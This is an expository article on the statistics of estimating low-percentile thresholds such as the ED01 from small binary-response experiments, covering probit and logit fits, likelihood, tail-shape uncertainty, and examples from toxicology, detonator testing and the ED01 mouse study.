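# Estimating low-percentile thresholds from small binary-response experiments

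## Thresholds, response curves and their low percentiles

A binary-response experiment is a series of trials, each with only two possible outcomes. The experimenter picks a stimulus level (a dose of poison, an electric current, the speed of a projectile), applies it to one unit, and records whether the unit responded, such as whether an insect died or a detonator fired. A single trial doesn't show how close the unit came to the other outcome, so the experimenter needs many trials to learn how response depends on level. Biologists call such data quantal, and engineers who work with explosives call the experiment a sensitivity test.

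The usual summary of the results is the midpoint, the level at which half of all units respond. Pharmacologists write it ED50, for median effective dose; toxicologists write LD50 when the response is death; armour testers write V50, the velocity at which half the projectiles go through. Much safety work instead needs a level at which few units respond. A vest designer wants the velocity at which a bullet hardly ever penetrates, and the maker of an airbag initiator wants the highest stray current at which almost no initiators fire. Christensen (2024), in *Revisiting the Langlie procedure*, notes that the median suits research on why some materials are more sensitive than others, while practical questions of safety and function depend on extreme points such as the 1% and 99% levels.

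A low percentile is the level at which only a small share p of units respond, such as the ED10, ED05 or ED01. Estimating a high percentile is an equivalent problem, because the level at which 99% respond is also the level at which 1% fail to respond. Finney (1952) noted in *Probit Analysis*, the standard textbook of its day, that toxicologists cared far more about doses that kill nearly every insect than about the LD50, although they could estimate the LD50 most precisely from a fixed number of insects.

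### Hidden thresholds

In the standard model, each unit has a threshold under fixed conditions, a level below which it does not respond and above which it does. Finney prefers the term "tolerance", and Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, writes of the "individual lethal dose". Thresholds vary from one unit to the next for the same sorts of reasons that height and weight do.

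Experimenters can occasionally measure thresholds directly and then calculate the average and percentiles from those measurements. Finney describes an assay of the heart drug digitalis in which the experimenter slowly infuses the drug into an anaesthetised cat until it dies and records the dose, though any delay in the drug's effect makes the reading too high. Nobody has a comparable method for an insect or a fungus spore. Giving the same subject a series of rising doses works only if the earlier doses leave its resistance unchanged.

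Manufactured devices present the same difficulty. Neyer's *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs* uses the airbag initiator as the typical case. A current heats a wire inside energetic material, which ignites if the current exceeds that initiator's threshold. Firing destroys the initiator, and a current too weak to fire it often alters the contact between the wire and the material around it. Each initiator can therefore be tested only once, and the test shows only whether its threshold was above or below the current applied. An initiator that fires at 1.2 amperes, for example, had a threshold below 1.2 amperes.

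Bliss explains how to get a curve from inequalities of this kind. When a batch of insects receives a single dose, every insect whose individual lethal dose is at or below it dies, so the share that dies estimates the share of the population with thresholds that low. Repeating this with fresh batches at other doses gives an estimate of the cumulative distribution of thresholds, without measuring any individual threshold. This distribution is the response curve, which gives the probability of a response as a function of stimulus level.

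Small batches estimate the response curve poorly. Finney reports a calculation by the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan for two batches of five subjects, one given a dose that affects 25% of the population and the other a dose that affects 75%. Even with doses so far apart, the higher dose produces more responses in only 92% of such experiments, and the lower dose produces more in 2%.

The response curve can be defined without assuming that units have fixed thresholds. Finney allows that an individual's tolerance may change from one occasion to another, and *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (Christensen and Novik, 2026) defines the curve for an explosive as the probability of an explosion at each level. If units do have fixed thresholds, this probability is the share of thresholds below the level, but the formulas are the same either way.

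### The probit and logit curves

A few dozen trials cannot fix every point of an unknown curve, so experimenters normally assume its shape and estimate two numbers. The commonest assumption is that thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The response curve is then

P(x) = Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is the probit curve. The mean μ is the midpoint. The standard deviation σ is the spread: a small σ means that units are much alike and the curve climbs steeply, a large σ that it climbs slowly.

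Here x is usually the logarithm of the stimulus level. On the original scale, a few very resistant insects skew the distribution of tolerances to the right, and Finney shows that taking logarithms often makes it close to normal. Bliss found that this also made the fitted relation straight in the great majority of cases he and others had tried. Equal ratios become equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 units to 20 is the same distance as going from 50 to 100.

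The main alternative is the logit curve,

P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − μ)/s)),

which comes from a logistic distribution of thresholds. Its standard deviation is about 1.81 times the scale parameter s. Both curves are S-shaped and symmetrical about μ. SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, tells users that for most problems the choice between them makes relatively little difference, and Finney thought that only very large data sets could tell them apart. That reassurance holds for the body of the curve and is weakest at the extremes. The logit curve is also the one in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR fits the success of AI agents against the time a human expert needs for each task; there the curve slopes downward, because longer tasks are harder.

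Setting P(x) equal to p and solving for x gives the low percentile. For the probit curve,

x_p = μ + z_p σ,

where z_p is the point that cuts off a share p of the standard normal distribution. For the logit curve the corresponding formula is x_p = μ + s ln(p/(1 − p)).

One example will serve throughout. Suppose that a device has a midpoint of 100 units and that σ = 0.2 on a log10 scale. Since log10 of 100 is 2, the curve has μ = 2, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Roughly two thirds of the devices then have thresholds between 63 and 158 units. The percentiles follow from the formula:

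| Share responding | z_p | x_p (log10 scale) | Level in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ED50) | 0 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 10% (ED10) | −1.28 | 1.74 | about 55 |
| 5% (ED05) | −1.64 | 1.67 | about 47 |
| 1% (ED01) | −2.33 | 1.53 | about 34 |

The midpoint alone does not determine the lower percentiles. A second device with the same midpoint but σ = 0.3 would have an ED01 of about 20 units. Finney observes that two poisons can likewise have the same LD50 but differ considerably in their effects at other doses.

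The American entomologist Chester Bliss coined the word "probit". He lost his government post in the cuts of 1933 and went to London to study with the statistician R. A. Fisher, according to Greenberg (1980), in *Chester I. Bliss, 1899-1979*. Fitting an S-shaped curve by hand was laborious before electronic computers, so Bliss converted each observed percentage into its z value and added 5 to avoid negative numbers. A response rate of 1%, for example, has a probit of 2.67. On this scale the probit curve becomes a straight line, Y = 5 + (x − μ)/σ, which a biologist could draw through the points with a ruler. The pharmacologist J. H. Gaddum had published much the same transformation in 1933, and Finney traces the idea back to Gustav Fechner's experiments of 1860 on how well people judge which of two weights is heavier. Finney's book, first published in 1947, explained the method in detail for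 working biologists. The method had spread beyond biology by 1948, when Finney and Stevens listed the detonation of explosives among its uses in *A Table for the Calculation of Working Probits and Weights*.

### The chance at a level, and the level for a chance

People often confuse two questions about a response curve. The first is how likely a response is at a given level. In the example, a stimulus of 50 units has a z value of (1.70 − 2)/0.2, or about −1.5, so the probability of a response is about 6.6%. The second is which level, such as a dose or a current, gives a chosen probability. For a probability of 5%, the level is 47 units.

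A known response curve gives both the probability of a response at any level and the level that produces any given probability. With only a few dozen trials, the two have to be estimated differently. To estimate the probability of a response at 50 units, an experimenter can test every device at 50 units and count the responses, without assuming anything about the curve's shape. The level that gives a 5% probability is unknown at the start, so the experimenter has to search for it or infer it from results at other levels.

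Confusion between thresholds and percentiles has had consequences in explosives testing. The United Nations manual for classifying dangerous goods recommends a procedure that laboratories call the "1-in-6" test. For friction, the operator starts at a high load and steps down after each explosion, stopping at the first load that gives six trials in a row without one. The lowest load that caused an explosion becomes the material's "limiting" load. Christensen and Novik list several published studies that wrongly read this figure as the level with a one-in-six chance of explosion. At a level where the chance is one in six, six trials in a row will pass without an explosion about a third of the time, so the test can stop well above that level or continue well below it.

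The limiting load also depends on which loads the operator chooses, and the manual leaves that partly open. Christensen and Novik tested one batch of the explosive PETN both with the default loads and with every intermediate load included. The limiting load was 80 newtons with the default loads, which classifies the material as insensitive to friction, but 48 newtons with the intermediate loads included, which classifies it as sensitive. Results vary somewhat by chance between runs, but Christensen and Novik's simulations show that the choice of loads also changes the probability of each classification. A percentile, by contrast, is a property of the material, so two sound procedures with enough trials will converge on the same value.

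Toxicologists had a similar problem with the "minimal lethal dose", supposedly the smallest dose that can kill. Trevan attacked the idea in 1927. Finney adds that even measuring a hundred tolerances directly would not establish this dose, because a larger sample might well contain a more susceptible animal. Estimating the dose that kills 1% is less ambitious, but that dose has a definite value.

### Fitting the curve to a few results

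The standard way to estimate μ and σ is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a candidate pair of values is the product of the probabilities that the corresponding curve gives to the observed results. The estimate is the pair with the highest likelihood.

To illustrate the method with four trials, suppose that devices tested at 50 and 125 units did not respond, and devices tested at 80 and 200 units did. Under the true values in the example, μ = 2 and σ = 0.2, the probabilities of these results are 0.93, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.93, in ascending order of test level, and their product is 0.086. With σ = 0.1 the product drops to 0.028, because the steeper curve makes both a response at 80 and a non-response at 125 less likely. The product is largest, at 0.099, when μ = 2 and σ is about 0.33. These four trials therefore give the correct midpoint but overstate the spread by more than half, which lowers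 the estimated ED01 to about 17 units, compared with a true value of 34.

If the two middle results are swapped, so that there is no response at 80 units and a response at 125, every response lies above every non-response. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks towards zero, and maximum likelihood gives no usable estimate of the spread. Neyer cites M. J. Silvapulle's 1981 proof that a unique estimate exists only if the results overlap, meaning that the lowest response came at a lower level than the highest non-response.

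An estimate needs some statement of how far off it might be. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a rule that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time. For safety work the lower end matters most. A lower confidence limit is a value calculated to fall below the true percentile in a stated share of repeated experiments. In "a 95% lower confidence limit for the ED05", the 5% is the share of devices that respond at the ED05, and the 95% is the share of repeated experiments in which the limit would fall below the true ED05.

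In *New Methods for Sensitivity Tests of Explosive Devices*, Teller, Steinberg and colleagues (2016) randomly divided detonators from one production lot between two test plans and fitted a probit curve to each set of results, working directly in amperes. The 25 trials under the older plan gave a midpoint of 1.182 amperes and a spread of 0.0215; the 27 trials under the newer plan gave 1.192 and 0.0268. For the older plan, the approximate 95% interval for the midpoint ran from 1.170 to 1.194 amperes, about 1% either way. The interval for the spread, computed on a log scale, ran from 0.0099 to 0.0464, a factor of almost five. The formula for a low percentile multiplies this uncertain spread by z_p.

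## Why a low percentile needs more trials than the midpoint

If the estimated spread is uncertain, any low percentile calculated from it is uncertain too. Testing directly at the low level does not solve the problem, because each trial there yields little information. Standard formulas give the size of both effects.

### The information in one trial

Suppose an experimenter runs n trials at a single level where the true chance of a response is P. The observed share of responses will vary between experiments with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing an error in this share by the slope of the response curve converts it into an error in the level. An error of a few percentage points therefore becomes a small error in the level where the curve is steep and a large one where it is nearly flat.

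For the probit curve, the slope at a level z spreads away from the midpoint is φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z. Dividing the variance of the share by the square of this slope gives σ²/(n w(z)), with

w(z) = φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))].

When the spread is known, w(z)/σ² is the Fisher information from one trial about the position of the curve. The information from independent trials adds up, and the variance of the estimated position is approximately one divided by the total.

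w is about 0.64 at the midpoint, 0.34 at the 10% point, 0.22 at the 5% point and 0.07 at the 1% point. The curve is 15 times flatter at the 1% point than at the midpoint, while the random scatter in the share of responses is only one-fifth as large. Errors in the estimated level are therefore about 3 times larger for the same number of trials. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, matching the midpoint's precision takes about 9 times as many trials.

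The device in the earlier example has a midpoint of 100 units and σ = 0.2 on the log10 scale, which puts its true ED01 at 34 units. If an experimenter tests 20 devices at that level, there is an 82% chance that none responds. At 24 units, where only one device in a thousand responds, that chance is 98%. Twenty non-responses in a row are therefore almost no help in telling a 1% level from a 0.1% level.

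### The cost of not knowing the spread

An experimenter who already knew σ would do best to run every trial at the midpoint, estimate μ, and subtract 2.33σ to get the ED01. That estimate would be exactly as precise as the estimate of the midpoint. A low percentile needs more trials only because σ has to be estimated from the same few trials.

Trials at the midpoint give no information about the spread σ, because half the devices respond there whether the curve is steep or shallow. The information one trial gives about σ is z²w(z)/σ², which is zero at the midpoint, rises on either side, and then falls as responses or non-responses become rare. Neyer puts the peaks at about 1.575 spreads from the midpoint, close to the 6% and 94% points.

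With hats to mark estimates, the usual rule for the variance of a sum, applied to x_p = μ + z_p σ, gives

Var(x̂_p) = Var(μ̂) + 2z_p Cov(μ̂, σ̂) + z_p² Var(σ̂).

The first term is the uncertainty in the midpoint, which is the same for every percentile. The last term is the uncertainty in the spread multiplied by the square of z_p, which is 0 for the midpoint, 1.6 for the ED10, 2.7 for the ED05 and 5.4 for the ED01. Even a small error in the spread therefore becomes the main source of uncertainty far enough into the tail.

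The covariance in the middle term measures whether errors in the two estimates tend to go together. In large samples, it is zero if the experimenter places trials symmetrically about the midpoint. Placing more trials on the low side makes the two errors partly cancel in the estimate of a low percentile, which is one reason the rules for choosing test levels matter.

### Twenty trials, worked through

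An experiment with 20 trials might run 10 at each of the two levels that are jointly best for estimating μ and σ, which lie 1.138 spreads below and above the midpoint. For the example device, these levels are about 59 and 169 units, where 13% and 87% of devices respond. At both levels w is 0.392, so the 20 trials give 20 × 0.392 = 7.83 units of information about the midpoint, in multiples of 1/σ². For the spread, the multiplier is 1.138² × 0.392 = 0.507, and the total is 10.14. Neyer gives the same two multipliers.

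The variance of the midpoint is then σ²/7.83 = 0.128σ², and that of the spread is σ²/10.14 = 0.099σ². The covariance is zero by symmetry. For the ED01, the formula gives 0.128σ² + 5.41 × 0.099σ² = 0.661σ². The square root of this, 0.81σ, is the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error. The same steps give the other rows of the table. The last two columns list the standard errors in the example device's units and the number of trials each percentile would need to match the midpoint's precision at 20 trials.

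| Percentile | True level (units) | Standard error | Share of variance due to the spread | Range of 95% of estimates (units) | Trials to match the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED50 | 100 | 0.36σ | 0% | 72 to 138 | 20 |
| ED10 | 55 | 0.54σ | 56% | 34 to 90 | about 45 |
| ED05 | 47 | 0.63σ | 68% | 27 to 83 | about 62 |
| ED01 | 34 | 0.81σ | 81% | 16 to 71 | about 104 |

One standard error is a factor of 1.18 on the original scale for the midpoint, 1.28 for the ED10, 1.34 for the ED05 and 1.45 for the ED01. The ED05 needs about 3 times as many trials as the midpoint for the same precision, and the ED01 about 5 times as many.

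These errors matter more for safety than the factors alone suggest, because the chance of a response changes quickly with the level. About one experiment in six will put the ED01 at 50 units or higher, and the true chance of a response at 50 units is already 6.5%. If the estimate is 71 units, the top of the 95% range, 23% of devices will respond at a level reported as having a 1% chance of a response.

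The ratios of 3 and 5 do not depend on σ, but the size of the error does. A device with a tenth of the spread, σ = 0.02, would have an ED01 standard error of about 4%. Well-made hardware often has a small spread, so engineers can sometimes get a useful low percentile from an experiment that would be hopeless with animals.

When Teller and colleagues tested detonators, for example, the 25 trials under the older plan gave standard errors of 0.0062 amperes for the midpoint and 0.0084 for the spread. If the covariance is close to zero, the standard error of the ED01 is about 0.0205 amperes. That is less than 2% of the current but more than three times the midpoint's error, and reducing it to the midpoint's error would take about 11 times as many trials. That factor is larger than 5 because the older plan steps up and down around the midpoint, where trials are least informative about the spread.

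All of these calculations make a small experiment look more precise than it is. The variance formula is a large-sample approximation, and the two best levels depend on μ and σ, which are unknown at the start, so a real experiment must use some trials to find the right region. Neyer simulated tests that search for these levels and then concentrate on them. With a correct initial guess at the spread, the typical error in the 10% point after 40 trials was 0.43σ, against 0.38σ from the formula. For the 1% point after 60 trials, it was 0.54σ, against 0.47σ. These errors are 14% or 15% larger than the formula gives, which is equivalent to losing nearly a quarter of the trials, even though these experiments were two and three times as large as the one in the table.

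### Results that do not overlap

With 20 trials, the results may not overlap at all, a more basic problem that the formula does not account for. In the two-level plan, the overlap condition that Silvapulle proved requires at least one response among the 10 devices tested at 59 units and at least one non-response among the 10 tested at 169 units. Each has a probability of about 74%, so both happen in only 55% of experiments. The other 45% give no usable estimate of the spread, even though the levels are the best ones under large-sample theory.

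Suppose that none of the 10 devices responds at 59 units and 8 of the 10 respond at 169. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step at 169 units. Its spread is zero, so every percentile has the same value and the estimated ED01 is also 169 units, although 87% of devices actually respond at that level. If instead all 10 respond at 169 units and none at 59, the step could be anywhere between the two levels.

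Adding a third test level greatly reduces the risk of an infinitely steep fitted curve. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, studied experiments with equal groups at the 10%, 50% and 90% points of a logit curve. The risk was 12.2% with 10 subjects per dose, 1.5% with 20 and 0.003% with 50. The middle group almost always contains both outcomes, so a single response at the lowest dose or a single non-response at the highest is enough to create the overlap that keeps the slope finite.

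Wider spacing makes stray results rarer. Vågerö and Sundberg mention one design, with doses very far apart, that had only a 30% chance of giving a finite estimate. But levels well away from the midpoint are also the informative ones for the spread, so the experimenter faces a trade-off. In sequential designs, the experimenter chooses each level based on the results so far and handles this trade-off by searching for overlap first.

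Vågerö and Sundberg point out that some statistical programs print finite estimates even when the data do not overlap. These estimates depend on where the program's search happened to stop. In an experiment with one stimulus variable, sorting the results by level shows whether they overlap, which is worth checking before reading any percentile off the output. If they don't, Vågerö and Sundberg advise stopping or adding more subjects at new levels. The curve is probably steeper than the experimenter expected, but the results put no lower bound on the spread.

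### A spread that comes out too small

Overlap guarantees that an estimate exists, but the estimate can still be poor. Maximum likelihood picks the curve that best fits the observed results, including their chance variation, and in small experiments that curve is often steeper than the true one. Neyer found this bias in simulated sequential tests, at least when the experimenter's initial guess at σ was no larger than the true value. The bias also reinforces itself, because an algorithm that uses a low estimate of σ to choose the next level tests too close to the midpoint, which gives a better estimate of the midpoint but a worse one of σ.

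Vågerö and Sundberg reached a more reassuring result for their fixed three-dose designs. Among experiments that gave a finite estimate, the median estimated steepness was close to the true value, and they concluded that the main danger was the infinite estimates. The two-level plan with 20 trials helps reconcile the two findings. If a failure to overlap counts as a spread of zero, 59% of experiments underestimate the spread, compared with only 25% of the experiments with overlap. The direction of the error therefore depends on the design and on how the analyst treats experiments that fail. An analyst who accepts a near-vertical fitted curve at face value risks the more dangerous error, which is underestimating the spread.

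When estimating a low percentile, underestimating the spread is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the estimated spread of the example device is 20% too small and the midpoint is right, the estimated ED01 is 42 units instead of 34, and the true chance of a response at 42 units is 3.1%. If the estimated spread is half the true value, the estimated ED01 is 58 units, where 12% of devices respond. A spread that is 20% too large gives an estimated ED01 of 28 units, where about one device in 400 responds. That error might make a designer pay for unnecessary shielding, but it does not expose anyone to an unexpected hazard.

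Underestimating the spread also makes the experiment look more precise than it was, because the usual standard errors are proportional to the estimated σ. Teller and colleagues compared two test plans and expected the newer one to give a smaller standard error for the spread, but the reported figures were almost identical, at 0.0083 and 0.0084 amperes. The older plan's estimate of σ was 20% lower, which made its standard errors smaller too. The detonators had been divided at random, so the lower estimate was due to chance. With a common value of σ, the newer plan's standard error was about 20% smaller.

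An engineer with only one of these experiments could not notice the problem, because the low estimate of σ both raises the estimated ED01 and narrows the interval around it. Statisticians have developed corrected estimators and better intervals for small samples, but the standard output of a probit program usually includes neither.

Teller and colleagues also reanalysed the 27 trials under the newer plan with a Bayesian method, which combines the results with prior beliefs about plausible values of μ and σ. The 95% range for the spread was 0.018 to 0.077 amperes, wider than the 0.015 to 0.049 from the standard analysis on a log scale, even though the extra information should have narrowed it. They took this as strong evidence that the standard large-sample approximations are a poor guide for such small experiments. The upper limit is what matters for a low percentile, and the standard analysis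 put it much lower than the Bayesian one did.

### The ED01 mouse study

With enough trials, an experimenter can observe a low response rate directly and rely much less on a fitted curve. As a rough guide, Neyer says that estimating a small probability to within plus or minus half its value, with 90% confidence, takes about 10 responses. That means about 1,000 trials at one level for a probability of 1%, and 10,000 for a probability of 0.1%. Finding the level that has such a probability should take at least as many trials.

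In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried something close to this with mice. Regulators wanted to know how much cancer a chemical causes at low doses, which the tests of the day could not show. In *Reflections in Toxicology* (1974), the centre's director, Morris Cranmer, described the usual screening protocol, which gave 50 males and 50 females about the highest dose they could tolerate and the same number half that dose. High doses produce enough tumours to detect in small groups, but they don't show the response at the bottom of the curve.

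The centre fed female mice 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), a known carcinogen, at seven doses from 30 to 150 parts per million of their diet, and kept an untreated control group. The experiment used 24,192 mice in 81 treatment groups, according to a review published by the UK Food Standards Agency. It was designed to estimate the dose that raises tumour incidence by one percentage point, hence the name "ED01 study", although many toxicologists called it the "megamouse" study. Ordinary experiments could detect increases of about 4 to 6 points.

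Detecting a 1% response required careful design. Cranmer's team chose a strain of mice that almost never develops bladder tumours spontaneously but is very susceptible to them when fed 2-AAF. Background tumours would have made the response far harder to detect. With a 10% background rate, for example, an experiment needs nearly 15,000 animals in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11% at the 5% significance level. An 18-month pilot study helped the team choose doses that they expected to produce tumours in 1% to 64% of mice.

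The team also wanted to know when tumours appeared, so it killed some mice on a schedule and let others live out their lives. Dividing the animals by dose and time left an average of about 300 mice per group, in which a 1% response is three mice with tumours.

Farmer, Kodell and colleagues (1980), in *Dose and time responses models for the incidence of bladder and liver neoplasms*, fitted probit curves to the results. Bladder and liver tumours became more common and appeared earlier as the dose rose. But according to the Food Standards Agency review, there were too few bladder tumours below 60 parts per million to fit a curve for their timing.

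Much of the later argument was about whether any dose of 2-AAF is low enough to cause no tumours. (Toxicologists call this a threshold too, but they mean one dose for a whole population.) The centre's published summary described a nearly linear response and dismissed a no-effect dose. A task force of the Society of Toxicology reanalysed the data, taking more account of when each tumour appeared, and concluded that 2-AAF had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 parts per million. Farmer and colleagues, more careful than either, found that the liver data strongly supported the absence of a no-effect dose, while the bladder data were only consistent with it.

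A later calculation by Purchase and Auton, described in the Food Standards Agency review, shows why the data could not settle the bladder dispute, which was about the low-dose end of the curve. For the small difference in bladder tumours at the lowest dose to reach statistical significance, that dose group alone would have needed 27,000 mice, more than the entire experiment used.

Biologists later suggested an explanation for the bladder results based on how 2-AAF affects cells, rather than on more tumour counts. At high doses, 2-AAF damages the DNA of bladder cells and also makes the cells multiply, which adds to the effect of the damage. At lower doses, only the DNA damage should remain. A volume from the National Academies Press describes the resulting hypothesis that the bladder response is curved at high doses and linear at low ones. If that is right, the task force was correct that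 the curve bends but wrong to infer a dose with no effect.

The ED01 study's results were therefore fairly clear for the liver but unclear for the bladder, even though both came from the same mice. To study lower response rates, researchers later turned to a cheaper animal. The ED001 study used 40,800 rainbow trout from a population in which only about 0.1% develop liver cancer spontaneously. Even with this many animals, experimenters still have to rely on assumptions about the curve. Cranmer estimated that distinguishing a probit curve from a logit curve at response rates between 2% and 4% would take several thousand animals, with no guarantee that either curve would hold at lower rates.

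## How the assumed shape of the curve decides the tail

The errors calculated so far all depend on the assumption that the response curve is a probit curve. If it isn't, more trials at the same levels only bring the estimate closer to a wrong value. Near the middle of the curve the mistake is mostly harmless, but far enough down the tail the choice of formula affects the answer more than the data do.

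### Curves that agree in the middle

A probit curve and a logit curve with the same mean and standard deviation look almost identical on a graph. Both are symmetrical, so a fair comparison also needs a skewed curve, such as the Weibull:

P = 1 − exp(−(X/α)^β).

Here X is the stimulus level on its original scale, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, used this curve for vision experiments because it generally fits data on how well people detect faint contrasts. On a log scale, Weibull thresholds have a longer tail at the low end than at the high end.

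The table compares the three curves when all have the same mean and spread σ. Distances are measured from the mean, and the figures in brackets are levels, in units, for the example device.

| Share responding | Probit | Logit | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (100) | 0 (100) | +0.16σ (108) |
| 10% | −1.28σ (55) | −1.21σ (57) | −1.30σ (55) |
| 5% | −1.64σ (47) | −1.62σ (47) | −1.87σ (42) |
| 1% | −2.33σ (34) | −2.53σ (31) | −3.14σ (24) |
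| 0.1% | −3.09σ (24) | −3.81σ (17) | −4.94σ (10) |
| One in a million | −4.75σ (11) | −7.62σ (3.0) | −10.3σ (0.9) |

The curves diverge at low levels because they fall at different rates. Halving the level divides a small chance of response by about 15 on the logit curve and by about 7 on the Weibull curve. On the probit curve, the divisor grows with each halving. The first halving below the ED01 divides the chance by nearly 160, and the second divides it by about 1,350.

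### What a few dozen trials reveal about the shape

The 20-trial plan in the previous section put 10 devices at 59 units and 10 at 169, the best levels for estimating the midpoint and spread. Suppose one device responds at the lower level and nine at the higher. Each of the three formulas has two adjustable numbers, so each curve can pass exactly through 10% and 90%. All three fits then have the same likelihood, and no number of extra trials at those two levels would help to choose between them.

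| Curve fitted to the same 20 results | ED05 | ED01 | 0.1% level | One-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 51 | 39 | 28 | 14 |
| Logit | 50 | 33 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Weibull | 46 | 27 | 12 | 1.2 |

Testing at more levels helps only if the samples are large. In *probit vs. logit*, a post to a statistics mailing list, Feiveson (2010) matched a logit curve to a probit curve as closely as possible and found the biggest gap about two standard deviations above the midpoint, where the curves give 97.0% and 97.9%. By symmetry, they give 3.0% and 2.1% at the same distance below it. Even an experimenter who knew both curves exactly would need about 2,000 trials at that lower level for an 80% chance of telling them apart. Three standard deviations below the midpoint, the curves give 0.6% and 0.13%, and the same chance would require roughly 900 trials.

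Formal tests can't be relied on to identify the right curve from a small sample. Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, reviewed the available methods and judged them only modestly effective because they need fairly large samples. *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a logit model was fitted to data with normal errors. A standard test detected the mismatch in only 20% of samples of 1,000 and 56% of samples of 5,000.

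The true tail may not follow any of these formulas. Suppose that 2% of the example devices came from a faulty production run with a midpoint of 20 units. The ED01 of the whole lot would then be about 20 units, not 34. An experimenter who tests 40 devices has a 45% chance of picking no faulty ones. Even if the sample includes one, it will probably go unnoticed, because a faulty device tested near 100 units responds, as half of the sound ones do.

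### Responses without a stimulus

Some units respond for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Insects die in untreated batches, for example, and mice develop tumours on a clean diet. Others fail to respond at levels where success should be certain. A more general curve allows for both:

P(x) = c + (1 − c − d)F(x),

where F is the probit, logit or other curve, c is the background rate of response at zero dose, and d is the lapse rate, the share of failures that remains at very high levels.

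With a background rate of 5%, no dose has a total response rate of 1%. The experimenter therefore has to redefine the ED01 as the dose at which F reaches 1%, where the stimulus triggers a response in 1% of the units that would not have responded anyway.

Ignoring the background also distorts the fit. Suppose the example device has a background rate of 5% and an experimenter tests large samples at 34 and 100 units. About 6% will respond at the lower level and 52.5% at the higher. A plain probit curve through those two points has a spread of 0.29 instead of 0.2 and puts the ED01 at 21 units instead of 34, which errs on the safe side. But the results would be the same if there were no background and the devices really followed the flatter curve. An analyst who assumed a 5% background rate in that case would report an ED01 of 34 units, a level at which the stimulus makes about 6% of devices respond.

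Only an untreated control group can distinguish between the two explanations, and a small one is unreliable. If the background rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 untreated units responds. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) warns that experimenters often fix such rates at a default value without checking it, which may bias the main estimate by an unknown amount.

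### Lapses

Lapses at the high end of the curve cause a similar error. Because the likelihood is a product of probabilities, a single result that is nearly impossible under the curve can outweigh many ordinary ones. For the example device, a non-response at 400 units has a probability of about 0.13%. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes it 17 times more likely, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate one failure, which lowers the low-percentile estimates.

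Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer tries to detect a faint visual stimulus in six blocks of 50 trials, choosing between two alternatives in each trial. After 299 trials, the fitted slope at the 50% point of F is 1.045. On the last trial, at the highest stimulus level, the observer blinks and guesses wrongly. If the analyst assumes that lapses never happen, this one error lowers the slope to 0.560. The fitted curves imply that the 50% point moves only from 1.45 to 1.36, but the 1% point falls by almost two thirds, from 0.55 to 0.20. Failures of AI agents on short, easy tasks can flatten METR's fitted curves in the same way.

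Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate with the other parameters but limiting it to between 0 and 6%. In the blink example, this restores the slope to 1.062. They ran simulations with seven ways of placing the trials, lapse rates of up to 5%, and 120 to 960 trials. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the slope up to 30% too low, and extra trials did not reduce that bias. With a free lapse rate, the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, but 120 trials were too few for reliable results under some placements.

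Nicolaas Prins cast doubt on this remedy when he repeated the simulations in 2012. According to the abstract posted by the University of Mississippi, he confirmed the bias from assuming no lapses but found that systematic bias remained after freeing the lapse rate, and that the problem was worst when an adaptive method chose the stimulus levels. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting such curves, problems arise when few or no trials lie where the curve has nearly levelled off, because the data then contain almost no information about the lapse rate. An experimenter who puts every trial near a low percentile has few or no trials in that region, though this also leaves few trials in which a lapse could bias the fit.

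### A third parameter, or several curves

A more flexible formula is an obvious response to doubt about the shape. Yu, Li and Chen (2020), in *A three-parameter logistic regression model*, raise the logit curve to a power:

P(x) = [1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx)))]^(1/λ).

The curve is the ordinary logit when λ = 1 and asymmetrical for other values. The simulated experiments had 30, 60 or 120 trials and used a sequential design aimed at chosen percentiles. When the ordinary logit curve was correct, the extra parameter raised the combined error for the ED10, ED25 and ED40 by only about 2% with 30 trials. When the true curve was asymmetrical, the flexible model reduced the error in the ED10 by about 15%. Part of this good performance comes from artificial data points, which the method adds to represent prior information and prevent infinite slopes.

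The ED10 was the lowest percentile in these simulations, and a method that estimates it well may not estimate lower percentiles well. Two of the curves that generated the data, one with λ = 0.5 and one with λ = 2, share an ED25 of 114 and an ED50 of 130, and their ED75s are 148 and 144. But the ED01 is 74 on one curve and 49 on the other, and the 0.1% points are about 52 and 3. A third parameter can represent either tail, but trials near the middle of the curve barely help to choose between them.

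Yu and colleagues also fitted both models to data on wheezing among British coal miners. The estimated age at which 25% of miners have the symptom was 47.7 years with the ordinary logit and 48.1 with the flexible one. The estimates for 75% were further apart, at 81.9 and 88.7 years. The flexible model fitted the observed data much better, but Yu and colleagues called both estimates for 75% unreliable because they relied on extreme extrapolation.

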